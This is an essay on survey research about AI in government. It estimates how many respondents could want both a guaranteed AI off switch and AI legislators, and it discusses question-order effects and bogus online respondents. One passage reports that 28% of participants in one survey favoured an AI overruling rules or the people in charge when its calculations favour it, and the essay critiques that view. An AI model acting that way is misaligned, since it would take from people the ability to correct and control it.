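The minimum overlap depends heavily on how the pollster describes AI's political role. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, König (2022) asked 1,115 German adults to rate uses of AI on a five-point scale. About 10% gave a rating at or above the midpoint to letting AI make decisions in place of politicians or compete in elections. In IE University's 2021 survey, 46% of Germans supported giving seats to an algorithm. If the formula uses 10% instead of 46%, the sum falls below 100 and the two groups need not overlap.

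### How someone could want both

A person can want an off switch for the most powerful systems while thinking of an algorithm in parliament as a fairly ordinary program. Even if she imagines a very capable AI legislator, she may expect human members to outvote it and engineers to shut it down if it goes wrong.

That arrangement would be hard to design. If the government could switch off an AI legislator for voting the wrong way, it would in effect control the AI's seat. Someone else, such as a court or the voters, would have to control the switch. The proposal in the Rasmussen poll is even harder to combine with human control, because it would take power from most of the lawmakers who might otherwise decide to use the switch.

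Some proposals for AI in politics would give each citizen control of an AI system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes software agents that citizens could train on their own preferences and use as personal representatives. Gudiño-Rosero tested the idea on Brazilians' choices among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The language models predicted individual choices better than a rule that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their side. The algorithm in IE University's 2021 question would also have had access to respondents' data and served their interests, so some respondents may have thought they would have more control over it than over a politician.

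Other research suggests that many people accept AI in government if humans make the final decision. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* found in three British studies that people preferred that AI advise politicians, citizens and experts rather than decide by itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a German experiment in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them.

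People may also trust an AI system more than the company behind it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies, so at least 21% trusted the chatbots but not the companies. Someone with both views has good reason to want AI in politics and an off switch that the company doesn't control.

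### Surveys that come close to asking both

No published survey appears to have asked the same people about both an off switch and replacing politicians with AI, so there is no published data on how answers to the two questions relate. A few surveys have asked about similar subjects.

A 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make national decisions and that over 70% wanted governments to take strong measures to limit automation in businesses. The two shares add up to a little over 95%, so they could come from almost entirely different people. A person could also hold both views consistently, since she can want the government to protect her job and think AI would run the government better.

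The Global Dialogues come closer to answering this question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the sixth round, in which about 1,030 people took part in August 2025. Of these, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. About eight in ten preferred AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if that makes it slower. At least 18% must have given both answers, which is nearly half of those who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives.

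The table compares this result with the earlier examples and with the ninth round, in which most participants said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. All figures are percentages.

| View on control | View on AI in politics | Minimum who hold both | Share of the group in the second column | Same respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch: 86 | AI makes important national decisions: 25 | 11 | 44 | No |
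| Guaranteed off switch: 86 | Algorithm takes some seats: 51 | 37 | 73 | No |
| Guaranteed off switch, ages 18–34: 74 | AI controls most policy, under 40: 41 | 15 | 37 | No |
| AI should ask permission: about 80 | AI could decide better than representatives: 38 | 18 | 47 | Yes |
| AI should never decide the rules: 65.8 | AI could decide better than representatives: 36.6 | 2 | 7 | Yes |

People who think AI could decide better than a politician may simply have a low opinion of politicians, so neither of the last two pairs is a contradiction. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that only 8.4% wanted a human to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to. Most participants apparently didn't want to hand over their decisions to anyone.

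According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 28% of participants thought an AI should overrule existing rules or the people in charge when its calculations point to a better result. This view is harder to reconcile with human control, since an off switch exists so that people can overrule an AI that disagrees with them. Anyone who supports both would have to explain which should take priority. However, the question assumes that the outcome would be better, so some participants may have agreed without thinking about who would check the calculation.

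*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores the Global Dialogues samples from 0 to 1 on how well they match the world's population. They score above 0.97 on gender, but average only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. The minimum overlaps still hold for the participants. The Collective Intelligence Project has made its dataset public, so researchers could look for the actual overlap.

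König's German survey provides some evidence that people who value control more tend to be less keen on AI in power. He asked respondents how important it was that citizens can contest political decisions and that politics includes different views. People who rated these as more important were less supportive of AI taking decisions for politicians. But all the traits he measured together explained only about 16% of the variation in support for this, so there were probably many exceptions.

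His results also suggest that people answer fairly consistently when the questions concern only AI's role in government. The six uses ranged from routine paperwork to standing for election, and people who accepted a far-reaching use usually accepted the milder ones too. He found only weak evidence that support came from discontent with politics. This counts against the idea that people who support AI in government are mainly expressing anger at politicians, although his questions, unlike IE University's, did not propose a smaller parliament.

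### Whether the question changes the answer

People can judge AI differently depending on what they have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes an experiment with 11,000 people in eight European countries. Researchers asked them how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for public-sector jobs. Half answered about AI first, and half about humans first. Those asked about human recruiters first were less worried about AI, and those asked about AI first were more worried about human recruiters.

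Respondents received no new information in that experiment, so the order alone must have changed their answers. The university does not give the size of the effect, and hiring differs from lawmaking. But the Rasmussen question came with a reminder of dissatisfaction with politicians, and the off-switch question followed statements about losing control of AI. Each pollster may therefore have increased support for the proposal it asked about by bringing a different problem to mind.

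*Artificial Intelligence in Government* found larger changes when the descriptions themselves differed. About 1,200 British participants read short accounts of how the state handles taxes, benefits and bail. When the account described human officials doing the work, 45% wanted the state to use more AI. When it described AI's benefits and one drawback, 66% to 71% wanted it to use less. The drawback was that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully challenge its decisions, or that its workings were hard to understand.

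People can reasonably change their minds after learning about a drawback, so this does not show that their views are inconsistent. It does suggest that many had not considered the drawbacks beforehand. The accounts that mentioned only benefits raised trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but also increased people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions. People can evidently find AI in government both useful and unsettling, and a one-question poll will pick up only one of those reactions.

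### A pair of questions that would settle it

A pollster could find out much more with two questions about the same system:

- Should an AI system hold some seats in the national parliament, with the same voting rights as human members?
- If an AI system held seats in parliament, should people be able to overrule it and switch it off?

If most people who said yes to human control said no to AI seats, the two sets of poll results would reflect the views of different people. If most said yes to both, the pollster would still need to know whether their views were stable. One way to check is to randomly vary the order of the questions. If support for AI seats was about the same in both orders, people probably saw no conflict between the two ideas. If support was much lower among those who had just answered the question about control, many people had probably not thought about the two together.

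The survey would need a large sample. If a tenth of 1,000 respondents supported AI seats, there would be only 100 supporters, and the margin of error for that group would be about ±10 points even before allowing for weighting. With 5,000 respondents, the group's margin would be about ±4 points. A large opt-in sample would be cheaper than a large probability sample, but careless answers could distort the results.

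### Why small minorities are hard to measure

*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2020) compared six online sources of survey respondents, with at least 10,000 interviews from each. Three were opt-in survey panels, one was a website where people do small paid tasks, and two were panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. The researchers counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the US, gave several answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything.

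By that definition, 4% to 7% of interviews from the opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in each of the address-based panels. When the survey asked what leaders in Washington should get done, some people pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington. Ordinary checks missed most bogus respondents, 84% of whom passed an attention question and 87% of whom passed a check for answering too fast.

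A simple formula shows how such people affect a poll:

poll result = (1 − c) × t + c × y

Here c is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, t is the true level of support among everyone else, and y is how often careless respondents say yes. Suppose 6% of respondents answer carelessly and say yes half the time, while 5% of the rest hold the view. The sincere respondents add 0.94 × 5, or 4.7 points, to measured support, and the careless ones add 0.06 × 50, or 3 points. Measured support is then 7.7%, and about two in five of the yes answers are careless.

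If true support is 86%, the same careless respondents reduce the result to 83.8%. The two errors are about the same size (2.7 and 2.2 points), but lowering 86% to 84% doesn't change the conclusion, while a result of 7.7% makes a rare view look about 50% more common than it is.

Bogus respondents in actual surveys say yes more often than that. Kennedy and colleagues found that 78% of them approved of President Trump and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law, although few Americans approve of both. If the careless 6% said yes 80% of the time, the rare view would appear to have 9.5% support, while the large majority would stay at almost 86%.

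The problem can be much worse among young people. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* examines a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. A month later, Pew asked the question with identical wording in a probability panel of 5,140 adults, and only 3% of those under 30 agreed. If the 3% is right, at least 17% or 18% of the young respondents in the opt-in poll were bogus, even if all of them agreed with the statement.

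Careless answers can also create a false overlap between two views. Someone who says yes to everything will be counted as wanting both an off switch and AI control of government. A minimum overlap of 37% is much too large to consist only of such people. But the 15% for young American voters is smaller than the share of bogus answers that Pew's comparison implies for under-30s, so it could consist entirely of people who agreed with whatever they read.
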